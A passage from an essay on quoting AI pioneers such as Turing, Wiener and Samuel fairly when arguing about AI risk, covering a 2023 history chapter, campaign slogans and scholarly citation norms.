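With more room, an advocate could add Turing's own doubt from the same lecture. He said that only a machine's actual behavior could prove his contention that machines can closely simulate the human mind, "if indeed it can be proved at all".

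A skeptic who wants to show that a leading computer scientist rejected the worry could write:

Pioneers disagreed about the danger of losing control of machines. Norbert Wiener argued that people might understand a machine's actions too late to stop it. IBM's Arthur Samuel, who wrote a program that learned checkers, replied in *Science* in 1960 that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

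This takes 62 words. Readers learn why Samuel's opinion is interesting and that he worked for a company that sold computers. The skeptic may want to drop the last sentence, because it shows that a machine without a will could still be dangerous. But without it, Samuel seems to have settled the matter.

The skeptic need not mention Samuel's later concession about a brain-like machine, since the passage does not suggest that Samuel ruled one out. He would have to mention it if he wrote that Samuel had proved machines will always obey, because the concession contradicts that claim. He should also check the quotation against *Science* before printing it, because the widely available extract has many cuts.

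### A history that begins with Turing

Burden and colleagues show that an advocate can quote the pioneers and still be candid about them. Their 2023 chapter is a history of research on preventing AI catastrophes, and they end by calling for much more of that research. They begin with Turing, quoting his admission that he lacked convincing positive arguments and his defense of conjecture as a source of useful research, rather than his line about machines taking control.

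Burden and colleagues quote Good's passage on the intelligence explosion, including its proviso about a docile machine, and say only that it "hints at" possible risks. They also report that the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-edited the book containing their chapter, put Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in an approaching singularity to belief in the Rapture. They call his skepticism "perfectly reasonable" because the early ideas had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them.

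An advocate loses little by admitting this, because the chapter's argument for taking the danger seriously rests mostly on later work and doesn't depend on Turing having been right in 1950. Readers who learn early that the first ideas were speculative may also trust the chapter's stronger claims about recent research more readily.

The chapter has two flaws. It states that von Neumann first used the term "singularity" for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid, but mentions Ulam only in an endnote, so a reader who skips the notes will think von Neumann wrote this down. It also introduces Turing's defense of conjecture with "he adds", as if it followed his admission, although it comes earlier in his paper. This does little harm, because Turing meant both remarks.

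### Slogans and speeches

Campaigners might reply that this much care is impractical. A placard has room for perhaps a dozen words, and a speaker who stops to explain *Erewhon* will lose the audience. If only one side is this careful, it may also lose the argument to a less scrupulous opponent.

A short format may omit a great deal, but it may not imply something false. One way to check is to imagine showing the reader the full passage afterwards. The short version was unfair if he then has to give up something it led him to believe. A reader of the 67-word version who looks up the lecture will discover Turing's joke about intellectuals, but he won't have to revise any belief. A reader of PauseAI's home page will discover that the forecast was conditional, and that nothing in the lecture supports the ban demanded above Turing's picture.

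Many scholars seem to accept a similar distinction. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, about a quarter of the respondents said the citation oversimplified their work, but 44 percent of them still considered it appropriate. Some said it had lost the fine details but was correct overall. The American Historical Association accepts that historians have to simplify when they speak to the public. It asks them to convey some of the complexity and never to misrepresent the record to win arguments as advocates.

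Brevity makes fair citation harder. The Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* points out that the shorter a passage is, the more its meaning depends on what surrounded it. The safest slogan may therefore contain no quotation. "Alan Turing discussed machines taking control in about 1951" is true and, at nine words, is one word shorter than PauseAI's extract.

A paraphrase can also mislead, even when the original is printed beside it. One website prints Turing's whole lecture with a summary in which he "anticipates" that "machines will take over". The summary omits his supposition, which readers can find in the lecture's last paragraph. Listeners can't check the original during a speech, so the speaker has to include any condition that matters in the same sentence as the claim.

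Campaigners can also choose a pioneer whose words need less editing. Nobody can make a fair slogan about AI out of von Neumann's remark, but a speaker could say, "If people cannot interfere with a machine once they start it, Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, they had better be sure of its purpose." That sentence has 24 words and keeps Wiener's condition that people cannot interfere.
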